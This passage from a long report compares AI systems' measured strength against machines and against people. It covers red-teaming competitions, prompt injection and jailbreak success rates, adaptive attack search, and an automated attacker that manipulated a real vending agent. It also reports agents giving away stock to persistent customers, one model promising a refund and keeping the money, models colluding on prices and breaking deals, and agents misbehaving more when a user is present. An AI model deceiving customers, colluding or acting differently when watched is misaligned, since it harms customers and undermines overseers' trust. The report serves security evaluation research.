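| Newspaper, older version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Nearly 70 journalists | Over $1,000 in the red |
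| Newspaper, newer version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same journalists | Held out, then gave everything away |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of human customers, because the model, tools, stock and trial length also changed from row to row. Opus 4.6 is newer than any Claude model in the real shops and might have resisted the journalists better. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions as messages piled up, which could happen with friendly customers too.

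The newspaper trial is still strong evidence that the second phase's results depended on its customers. The newer version mostly avoided losses when it served Anthropic's employees, but it gave everything away within two weeks of starting to serve people who were new to the game and had good reason to keep trying.

Persistence alone can defeat an agent that usually makes the right choice. If an agent refuses a bad request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, its chance of refusing 140 attempts in a row is only about 24%. A test with only one attempt would almost always record a refusal.

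A single customer can also affect a shop's profits far more than a test score. Suppose a shop earns $1 from each ordinary customer, but one customer in 1,000 talks it out of $2,000 worth of goods. The shop loses about $1 per customer on average. In a test like tau-bench, the same customer would lower the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

These customers were not typical either. Many worked at AI companies and enjoyed breaking the agent, and Anthropic had invited the journalists to test it. An ordinary shop would probably meet fewer people trying to trick the agent, although free goods would give customers a reason to learn the tricks and tell their friends. Andon Labs accepts some loss of realism to find more faults. Fortune (2026) reports that it has since opened a store and a café where agents recruit human staff as well as dealing with customers.

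Agents can make opposite mistakes with simulated and real customers. In the simulated year, Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, but kept the money because "every dollar matters". Seymour Cash gave real customers too many refunds. The models and instructions also differed, so the customers may not be the reason, but a developer who had seen only the simulation would have worried about too few refunds rather than too many.

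Language models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and an agent that suspects this may behave differently in a simulation than in a real shop. Andon Labs wrote in 2025 that it might move to less hostile settings if its agents became aware of how unusual their situation was.

### Ladders of models and simulated negotiations

Some tests involve no simulated people because the models play each other. In Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, language models compete at chess, poker and Werewolf. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the two highest ratings in both chess and Werewolf. Like the ratings on chess engine lists, the chess ratings are not on the human rating scale.

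Werewolf is a game of persuasion. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the others, the villagers, must identify them through discussion and votes. Google presents it as a test of the communication and negotiation skills that agents need to work with people.

The ratings show only how well a model plays against other models. Google's example of good play is noticing when a player's votes contradict their statements. That would help against human liars too, but people also joke, stay silent or accuse someone on a whim. A model that reads and persuades other models well could misjudge all of this. Games with people in some of the seats would show how much of the skill carries over.

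A poker ranking can depend heavily on what it measures. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), 17 models played 20,000 hands at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 came first, while GPT-5.1 had placed seven positions below GPT-5. With the same pair of aces and the same shared cards, results in different games ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467.

In *Poker Arena*, seven models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips and finished first 14 times, but ranked only fifth on an average of nine measures of skill. As in the computer poker competition, a model can earn a high total by beating weak players. Vals AI found that the models with the worst results played too many hands and rarely bet. A model that profits from those habits may look stronger than it would against people who don't have them.

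A machine opponent in a negotiation can accept terms that a human rival might refuse, and then break them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of the simulated shop in which three models ran rival vending machines and could email each other under false names. The models began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure depends on how readily the other two models colluded, so it does not predict what Opus 5 would earn against human shopkeepers.

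*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studies agents that bargain on a user's behalf. When a simulated user was present, the agent won better terms but also misbehaved more often. Both effects appeared with all three models used to simulate the user, so they don't depend on one particular model. But the researchers chose their main user model because it stuck to its assigned requirements and understood the proposed terms correctly. Real users change their minds and misread offers, so the effects could be larger or smaller with them.

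## Automated attackers and human attackers compared

The journalists who emptied Anthropic's shop were informally red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Security testers can replay a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier systems, run a program that adapts each attempt to the last result, or ask people to attack. People also adapt, so if they do better than a fixed list, the reason may be human skill or just adaptation.

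The tests in this section use two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the attacker gives an agent instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user, often by putting them in an email or web page that the agent reads.

### Attempts, attackers and tasks

Testers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. For the same system, this rate can be tiny or close to 100%, depending on whether they count attempts, attackers or tasks.

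*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a website where users try to make language models reveal secrets or break other rules. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but people could keep trying, and they eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they took on. Forty-one percent of users never solved any.

Gray Swan AI, a security company, has run two large public competitions in which people attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of them succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in which 464 people made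 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded.

| Test | Successful attempts | Success by a larger unit |
|---|---|---|
| Crucible | 2.0% | 49% of user–challenge pairs |
| First Gray Swan competition | 3.4% | Every scenario, for every model |
| Second competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 100% of 37 scenarios |
| Second competition, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 35% of 37 scenarios |

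The success rate per attempt does not determine the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or 324 per scenario on average. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, people would have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. They did so in only 35%. This may be partly because they made more attempts in some scenarios than in others, but the model's failures probably also clustered in a few weak spots.

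Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. In the second competition, people could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of all tries, but in 12.8% of the 67,634 tries that people submitted. Zou and colleagues calculated the first competition's overall rate of 12.7% by dividing by user sessions instead of individual attempts.

The attack success rate also depends on who takes part. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran a competition with more than 500 people and set the same task with and without a defence. The share of successful attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without a filter and 23.8% with one. The two versions of the task probably attracted different people, or people had more practice by the time they tried the second, since the filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to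 attack.

### Fixed lists and programs that adapt

Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their developers' own tests. Those tests had used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated methods. The team chose a stronger, adaptive method for each defence and produced attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

To attack agents, the team used a search program built from language models. One model proposed new versions of earlier attempts, and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The program then gave the first model a selection of scored attempts to improve on. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The table compares this search with a single fixed attack on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks.

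| Model | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filter on incoming text (PIGuard) | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Second run as a check (MELON) | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Marking of untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 0% | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Training against injections | 5% | 96% |

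The fixed attack had one try per scenario and the search had up to 800, so some of the difference comes from the number of tries. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by having the same language model attack a target either through independent attempts or by refining its attack after each response. With the same number of queries, refining succeeded more often, and its advantage grew as the number of queries increased.

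The search also works better with information about the defence. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, its success rate rose from 76% with no such information to 95% with a full description.

A fixed list can still be a hard test if the attacks are new. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks from their competition and replayed them against 19 models. One query made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Ten queries raised this to nearly 100% for most models.

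Older attacks can be almost useless. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tried to reproduce several published attacks as fixed templates and reported no successes in 40 attempts on recent models. Developers can train new models to resist known attacks. The templates may also have been weaker than the originals, some of which came from programs that adapted to their targets.

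### People against automated attacks

In early comparisons, human attackers succeeded far more often than automated ones. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared expert human attackers with six automated attacks on four defences. A peer review reproduced in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives figures that appear to come from that study. People succeeded 51.7% of the time against one defence, compared with 8.3% for the automated attacks combined. The rates were 75.4% versus 10.0% against a second defence and 87.9% versus 68.3% against a third.

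These gaps reflect the attack format as well as human skill. The people could hold a conversation, and their successful attacks averaged more than five messages, while few automated attacks at the time were designed for more than one turn. A program with the same freedom might have closed some of the gap.

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's conversations for dangerous content, show how much the definition of success matters. In the first test, Anthropic gave people ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as "universal" only if it got detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes grading answers by how many expected topics they covered, so a vague answer did not count.

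Anthropic then tested a more practical version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the model without classifiers. In February 2025 it opened a public challenge with eight levels. No one passed all eight in the first five days, but four of the 339 active participants eventually did, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

Those four people were 1.2% of the attackers. This figure is not comparable with the 4.4% for machine-written prompts, because a prompt needed only one success while a person had to pass eight levels. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the defence worked better against people. The more important result is that one person found a universal jailbreak, since the system was meant to prevent any.

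Human attackers do not always succeed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) tested a successor with more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. No attack got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

Nasr and colleagues compared people and their search program on the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence.

| Attacker | Share of scenarios broken |
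|---|---|
| Search program, one run | 69% |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75% |
| All participants together | 100% |

The human attackers' success rate was 100%, but a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The automated search had only one run. If its failures were purely due to chance, three independent runs would break about 97% of the scenarios. Some scenarios were probably harder for it than others, so the real gain from extra runs would be smaller.

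The best person beat the program by only about two scenarios, and the program beat the two other people who tried all 29. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, so it is hard to say from these results which attacker was better. The results are still good evidence that an organisation relying on one run of this program would have missed weaknesses that a crowd could find.

### Evidence that automation does better

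On Crucible, Mulla and colleagues found that people who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted with it, against 47.6% for manual attempts. But "automated" here means that a person wrote a script to send attempts, and in more than half of these cases the person also made manual attempts. The result therefore compares people with software to people without it, and is little evidence about programs that attack on their own.

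The difference between automated and manual results also partly reflects persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. The researchers' initial rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who soon gave up tended to count as manual. Users who write scripts may also be more skilled. But people were more likely to automate hard challenges, which would make automation look worse than it is. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible.

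The best evidence for automated attackers comes from GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI announced in July 2026. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5 by self-play against a varied group of defending models, which learned to resist as it trained. This used about as much computation as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for its main models. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Adding more defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses.

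OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the second Gray Swan competition. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The 13% is too low to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues' collection contains 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1 in the competition, at most nine from any one scenario. People must therefore have beaten it in at least 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. Wallace and colleagues describe the human result as an average attack success rate, so the comparison may be between the average human attack and the best attack GPT-Red found after many tries.

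GPT-Red had other advantages. Its tools could report details of the target's output, such as the probability of each word, that participants did not get. GPT-5.1 joined only for the last part of the competition and faced fewer attempts than the other models. GPT-Red probably did better than the participants, but by a smaller margin than 84% to 13%. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not necessarily better than people in general, who may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would not try.

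GPT-Red also succeeded outside a simulation. Andon Labs had set up a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent, much like the shops in Project Vend. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to order a new one to sell at the same price. It also cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red then succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts. The stored human attacks all failed, although the automatic grader wrongly marked one as a success.

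Neither result shows how GPT-5.6 would perform against people making new attacks. The stored attacks could not adapt, and GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red. KataGo's defended versions also beat the adversaries they had trained against and then lost to new ones. However, Wallace and colleagues held back some scenarios and types of attack from training, and GPT-5.6 improved on those too, which is some evidence that it learned to resist more than GPT-Red's usual attacks. OpenAI says it will continue testing with people and outside organisations.

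Other automated attackers are much weaker than GPT-Red. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that two earlier attackers trained by reinforcement learning never succeeded against leading models, so they had nothing to learn from. It also notes that OpenAI has released neither GPT-Red nor the details of its training. A developer without access to GPT-Red therefore cannot assume that its own automated tests are as demanding as GPT-Red's.

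### Who succeeds, and on which models

A small number of people do most of the attacking. In the second Gray Swan competition, the 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, made roughly 88% of attempts. The 50 participants with the most successes also accounted for about 88% of successes. If these were largely the same people, they succeeded at about the average rate per attempt, and had more successes mainly because they made more attempts. On Crucible, one user made 37,698 attempts, 18% of the recorded total.

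Original discoveries may be even more concentrated. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. The largest worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the four groups that worked in the most scenarios came from a single person.

The results of small human tests depend heavily on who takes part. In Anthropic's public challenge, four of the 339 participants passed every level. A random group of 20 participants would have had about a 78% chance of including none of those four.

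Attacks carry over between models, but mostly from stronger defences to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from each model against the others. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the 276 that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on an easy target may therefore learn little that works on a hard one. A single successful attack on a well-defended model can also endanger many others.

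This also affects model rankings. OpenAI's o3 entered the first competition late, after people had already found attacks that worked on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the measured success rate of attacks on o3. Replays can also understate a weakness, since many attacks do not work every time even against the model they first beat.

Prizes affect what people look for. The first competition offered $171,800 for total successes, speed and being first to beat a model, which gave people a reason to reuse one effective approach as widely as possible. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge and deducted points for length. Anthropic's definition of success favoured people who could find one approach that worked on every question.

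A criminal may want only one success against one valuable target and be willing to spend months on it. None of these competitions tested the same system under different prize rules, so they do not show how much the prizes changed the results. But a low success rate in a contest that rewards quick or numerous successes is poor evidence of how an attacker with time to study a single system would perform.

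### How much of the difference is human

When the goal and the place of attack are set in advance, most of the difference between fixed tests and people seems to come from adaptation. In the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues gave to people, the fixed attack never worked, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants together always succeeded. The 31-point gap between the program and the participants includes the benefit of having hundreds of attackers, and the best individual was only six points ahead of the program.

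When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without trying it on the target, the attack did about as well as the average human attack in the Gray Swan scenarios. The same model did much better when it could query the target and revise.

Human attackers' lead over automated ones in such tests has probably shrunk and may have reversed. In the 2024 study, people did far better than automated attackers. In 2025 a search program nearly matched the best individual person, and in 2026 GPT-Red apparently did better than the participants in a public competition. These studies used different targets, rules and attackers, so they cannot show how fast the change happened.

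People may keep a larger advantage in deciding what to attack. OpenAI reports that specialists at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found flaws in one of OpenAI's agent products and at first thought an attacker could not use them. They then combined conventional security weaknesses with an attack on the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. A test that specified in advance where the attacker could write and what counted as success could easily have missed this attack.

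Earlier automated attackers were weak at this kind of discovery. OpenAI reported that they tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that failed. Developers now train attackers to vary their strategies more, but results on variety are harder to find than success rates. According to *AutoPI* (2026), Google's red-teaming for Gemini 4 rewards new techniques, but Google has not published figures on what share of possible attacks it covers.

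## How to tell whether a strength figure will carry over to people

Machine tests were misleading in chess, Go, poker and trials of language-model agents, for different reasons in each. A developer who has only machine results can still partly judge how far to trust them, because a full table of who beat whom contains more information than the ratings fitted to it.

### What one rating leaves out

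If three players form a cycle in which each beats the next 97% of the time, and they all meet equally often, they get equal Elo ratings. Those ratings predict 50% for every pairing. More games would not correct the predictions, because the ratings already match each player's average score.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to separate the part of a table that ratings can explain from the part they miss. The method starts by turning each win rate p into a lead in rating points, which is the Elo formula run backwards:

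lead = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)).

A player's rating is the average of their leads over everyone in the table, counting a lead of zero over themselves. The difference between two players' ratings is the rating part of their result, and the rest of the actual lead is the cyclic part. Ratings predict every result exactly only if, for any three players A, B and C, the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero.

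Suppose, in round numbers, that KataGo beats a competent amateur 99% of the time, the amateur beats the adversarial policy 99% of the time, and the adversarial policy beats KataGo 97% of the time.

| Pairing | Actual lead | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo over the amateur | 800 | 67 | 733 |
| The amateur over the adversary | 800 | 67 | 733 |
| The adversary over KataGo | 600 | −133 | 733 |

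Almost all of this table is cyclic. Based on the ratings, KataGo should win 68% of its games against the adversary, but it wins 3%. In a table with a hundred ordinary programs and one adversary, the average cyclic part would be small, so a developer should look at the largest cyclic entries as well as the average.

Balduzzi and colleagues also extended Elo to predict such results. Each player gets two extra numbers, a and b, and the predicted lead of player 1 over player 2 is

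r1 − r2 + (a1 × b2 − b1 × a2).

Both systems were fitted to results from seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and an older program called Zen. Three of the eight programs formed a cycle, in which the first tended to beat the second, the second tended to beat the third, and the third tended to beat the first.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with a value network, against AlphaGo with a policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
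| AlphaGo with a policy network, against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen, against AlphaGo with a value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended version was bound to do better because it has three numbers per player instead of one and was tested on the same results used to fit it. It can't predict how a new opponent will do until that opponent has played some games.

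The cyclic part can be large even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. The order is clearly A, B, C, yet the cyclic part is about 170 points in every pairing, and the method rates B above A. Bertrand and colleagues therefore use a different split, which does not require its main component to be an Elo rating. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that their split has at most one component without cycles but can have many cyclic ones.

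Luck can also produce results that look like a cycle. If three players are evenly matched and each pair plays 100 games, the sampling error of the cyclic part is about 20 points, so anything below about 40 could be chance. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found no cycles among eight language models over 31,472 games of Werewolf, but random samples of 1,000 games from the same data contained about two cycles each.

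Even with plenty of data, an average can hide how a model performs against individual opponents. In their poker results, Grok 4 won 271 mbb/hand, the third-best result of ten models, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. GPT-5 mini lost 949 mbb/hand, more than it would have lost by folding every hand, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

### Ratings that ignore duplicate opponents

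Developers often test against many versions of the same program, and these near-copies can distort the ratings. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, program A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three have the same rating. Adding a second copy of C puts B 400 points above A, because B beats both copies and A loses to both.

People can manipulate a leaderboard by entering extra copies of models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes raising a language model's rank by adding copies of models that it beats more easily than its rivals do. In simulations for *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), entering one copy of a model raised that model's rank by around eight places on average in some cases, though the very best models gained little.

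Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging. It uses a game in which two people each choose a player from the table, and each person's score is their player's lead over the other person's player. An equilibrium strategy for this game chooses players at random with certain probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most even probabilities. A player's Nash average is their average lead over opponents drawn with those probabilities.

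In the three-player cycle, each player gets a probability of one third. With a second copy of C, the two copies share C's third, and every player's Nash average is still zero. If one player beats everyone else, that player gets all the probability, so adding weak opponents changes nothing.

Nash averaging gives a useful warning about KataGo but a poor forecast of its results. In the example with the amateur and the adversary, the equilibrium gives KataGo and the adversary about 36% of the weight each and the amateur 27%, and all three tie, which correctly shows that KataGo is exploitable. But the adversary gets the same weight however rarely KataGo meets such an opponent in practice. Before anyone had trained the adversary, the same method would have given KataGo all the weight and shown no problem.

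Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its data and that users may have good reasons to prefer other weights. The probabilities can also jump after a small change in the results. Still, the method can reveal a biased set of tests. When the team applied it to 20 players on 54 Atari video games, the human player tied for first with the best programs of the time. The researchers concluded that the programs had looked better than people because too many of the games suited the programs.

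Nash averaging works only for two sides with opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players and any payoffs. The method looks for a joint plan, which gives a probability to every combination of the players' strategies. For each strategy, it calculates how much a player would gain by ignoring the plan and always using that strategy. It chooses the plan that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Each strategy's rating is its gain under the chosen plan, and the highest possible rating is zero.

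In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings equal Nash averages apart from a constant. Marris and colleagues tested them on a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. Changing the mix of players could make any of the three moves rank first by plain average, but the moves' deviation ratings stayed equal to one another as long as the population still contained the full cycle.

In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) used an equilibrium method to protect rankings against duplicate prompts as well as duplicate models. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank fell sharply with 250 extra prompts, but it stayed first under the equilibrium method even with 500. The test shows that the method resists duplicates, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's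 first place is weak evidence of quality because it also judged the answers.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the method closest to the problem of opponent-pool shift. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium like the one in Nash averaging, calculated from how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. It can change abruptly with the mix of users. In one example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3 in 80% of comparisons, while Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, also 80% of the time. The lottery always chooses model 1 if 51% of users speak English, but chooses models 1 and 3 about half the time each if 49% do.

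Khalaf and colleagues instead choose the probabilities that give the best result in the least favourable mix of users. They tested this on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers, with the votes grouped by prompt language. The ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it over four models and did better in its worst language group.

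This protects against a change in the proportions of groups the testers have already sampled. Neither it nor the other methods can protect against a group missing from the data, because they all only reweight existing results. A developer with no results against people therefore cannot forecast performance against them by choosing a better rating formula.

### Whether strong players stop forming cycles

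*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that in games people enjoy playing, cycles disappear as play approaches the highest level of skill. Developers of very strong systems would then have less to worry about. The paper represents such a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The top is widest around the middle and narrows towards both the best and the worst play.

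"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can have extremely long cycles at middling skill levels, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The players in this cycle first place stones in patterns that identify their strategies, then win or lose according to a prearranged table. Nobody plays like this, so the proof doesn't show that players will meet such cycles in practice.

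To look for the narrowing, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 programs for each of several games by varying their search depth and random choices. Some of the programs tried to lose. The team sorted the programs into layers, starting with a top layer of those that an equilibrium strategy would include from the full set. They removed these and repeated the calculation on the rest until no programs were left. The middle layers were the largest, as the theory predicts.

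The Go experiments used only 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, which are much smaller than the full board. The StarCraft II results came from about 900 AlphaStar agents, and the researchers warn that AlphaStar's training partly produced the shape. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, did not fit the theory. Neither did Blotto, in which players secretly divide units between several battlefields. In Blotto, the layers keep growing as play improves because strong players have to mix more strategies.

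Records of human games support the theory. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most cycles at middle ratings on Lichess and fewer at high ones, and *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The chess peak came at the ratings where most players are, so it may partly reflect the larger number of players there.

Wang and colleagues dispute Czarnecki and colleagues' theory by citing a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. In the simplest version of the theory, everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one, so a cycle has to fit inside a single layer. KataGo and a novice would then belong to the same layer, which would make the layers useless as a measure of skill. The version with equilibrium layers is looser and requires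 only that each layer as a whole do at least as well as the ones below it.

The theory doesn't help a developer who knows only that a system beats every opponent tried so far, as KataGo did. The theory could still be correct, because KataGo may be far from perfect play, and cycles might disappear closer to perfection, where by definition no opponent has an advantage. Wang and colleagues agree that KataGo must have weak spots, since nobody can compute perfect play in a game as complex as Go.

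The two sets of findings are compatible if cycles are rare among players trying to play well in general but easy to create by training against one opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues' search programs had no such training. Their StarCraft II data did include agents trained to exploit others, and they report that cycles began to emerge as those agents joined the population. They also warn that learning algorithms can find weak strategies that happen to beat their targets, and suggest that cycles cause more trouble for these algorithms than for people. A table of results among strong opponents that shows no cycles is therefore good evidence of how a system will do against similar opponents, but poor evidence of how it will do against someone who sets out to beat it.

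### Four checks and what each misses

The easiest check is to add opponents from different training lineages and report the score against each group separately. Liu and colleagues found that each of their three top-ranked models gained most from comparisons with models in its own family. They suspect that developers choose to release models that compare well with their own earlier or smaller ones. If a system does much better against models in its own family than against unrelated opponents, its overall rating probably overstates its strength.

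Programs from different developers can make the same mistakes. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudged rings of stones, as KataGo did, and rival poker teams simplified the game in similar ways. Adding test opponents built with a different method, such as a conventional search program or a model trained to imitate people, is therefore more useful than adding ones from another developer.

Another check is to freeze the system and train an opponent to beat it. This attacker should also play ordinary opponents, as Wang and colleagues' attacker did. If it loses to them but still beats the system, it has found a specific weakness. An attacker that beats everyone may just be a stronger player. An attack is also less alarming if training it takes more computation than the system itself used.

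This check has worked on more than one Go program. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues separately attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. The attacker won 90% of games when the program played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits the program was at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

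A failed attack doesn't show that the system is safe. When an attack succeeds, we still don't know how many people could use it. Pelrine, for instance, could not reproduce the gift attack against KataGo at the settings where the attacking program used it well.

A developer can also recruit a small sample of people whose strength is already known, such as chess players with FIDE ratings. Games against them place the system on the human rating scale, and this works best when the games are close. If the system wins all of 100 games, its true loss rate could still be as high as 3%, and its rating could be almost any number far above its opponents' ratings. A handicap can make the games more informative, but the result then applies to handicap games.

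The people in the sample should play under the same time limits and incentives as the eventual users. Even then, the sample will usually miss rare exploiters. If one person in 500 can find a serious weakness, a sample of 60 has only about an 11% chance of including such a person.

Testing the same people repeatedly shows whether they learn to play better against a system. Suppose 20 people play 50 games each against an unchanging system, which wins 90% of their first ten games and 80% of their last ten. With 200 games in each group, the drop is almost three times its sampling error, so it is probably real, but a single average over all the games would hide it.

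The testers have to keep everyone playing, or the later games will come mostly from people who were doing well or didn't mind losing. They also need to let some participants share notes if users will be able to. Even a long trial can't reproduce what happens when thousands of people start looking for weaknesses, or when success becomes worth a lot of money.

### When a change of opponents misleads

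The evidence points to six conditions under which a machine figure is likely to be wrong about people:

- The table of results has a large cyclic part. The score then depends heavily on which opponents turn up, and correcting for their ratings does not fix it.
- The test opponents share the system's code, data or training method. They are likely to share its blind spots and conventions, as self-play opponents do by design.
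- People can retry as often as they like. Even an attack that rarely works is then likely to succeed eventually.
- The system stays fixed while people learn. Anything they discover keeps working and can spread, whereas Libratus's developers could repair some weaknesses overnight.
- One bad result costs far more than an ordinary good result earns. An average can then look excellent while the system loses money or causes serious harm.
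- The game has more than two players, or the players share some interests. An equilibrium strategy then no longer guarantees a minimum result, and success may depend on knowing other people's conventions.

Each of these conditions does more harm when the others are present. Unlimited retries matter less if the developer repairs the weakness after the first success, and a fixed system is less of a problem if each person faces it only once. A customer-service agent that can issue refunds often meets most of the conditions, since customers can return, tell each other what worked and gain from its mistakes.

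Even when none of these conditions holds, ratings from separate pools can mislead because they are on different scales, as the ratings of chess engines and people are.

### When the figure is safe to use

A strength figure measured against machines is safe to rely on when no plausible change of opponents would alter the decision. In the earlier worked example, the system averaged 0.9 − 0.8a, where a is the fraction of its opponents who were exploiters. If an application needs an average of at least 0.7, that system is good enough unless exploiters make up more than 25% of opponents. If it needs 0.89, the limit is 1.25%, and the developer has to know much more about the users.

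The error also hardly matters when the gap in strength is large enough. Engine ratings may be off by 200 points on the human scale, but the strongest engines will still beat every person at ordinary chess.

A strength figure is most likely to carry over to people in a two-player game with opposed interests, if researchers have computed the system's exploitability and found it close to zero. Low exploitability means that no legal opponent, human or machine, can expect to beat the system by much. Cepheus comes close to meeting this standard in the fixed-bet version of poker. Nobody can calculate such a guarantee for larger games or for language-model agents.

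Machine tests are also a good way to check whether a new version has become worse at ordinary play. They are less reliable for choosing between versions. The defended KataGo, for example, was harder to exploit than the original but lost most of its games against it.

### The four domains compared

The table lists the clearest comparisons from each domain. "Too high" means that the figure measured against machines overstated the system's strength against people. The gaps are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared across domains.

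| Domain | Measured gap | Machine figure | Likely cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, network without search | Rated 2299 mostly against bots and 2895 against people | Too low | Separate rating scales; people missed errors that bots punished | Good for the gap, weak for the causes; one network |
| Chess, strongest engines | 3600 on an engine list converts to about 3360 against people | Too high | Engine lists exaggerate differences between engines | Weak; very few games against people |
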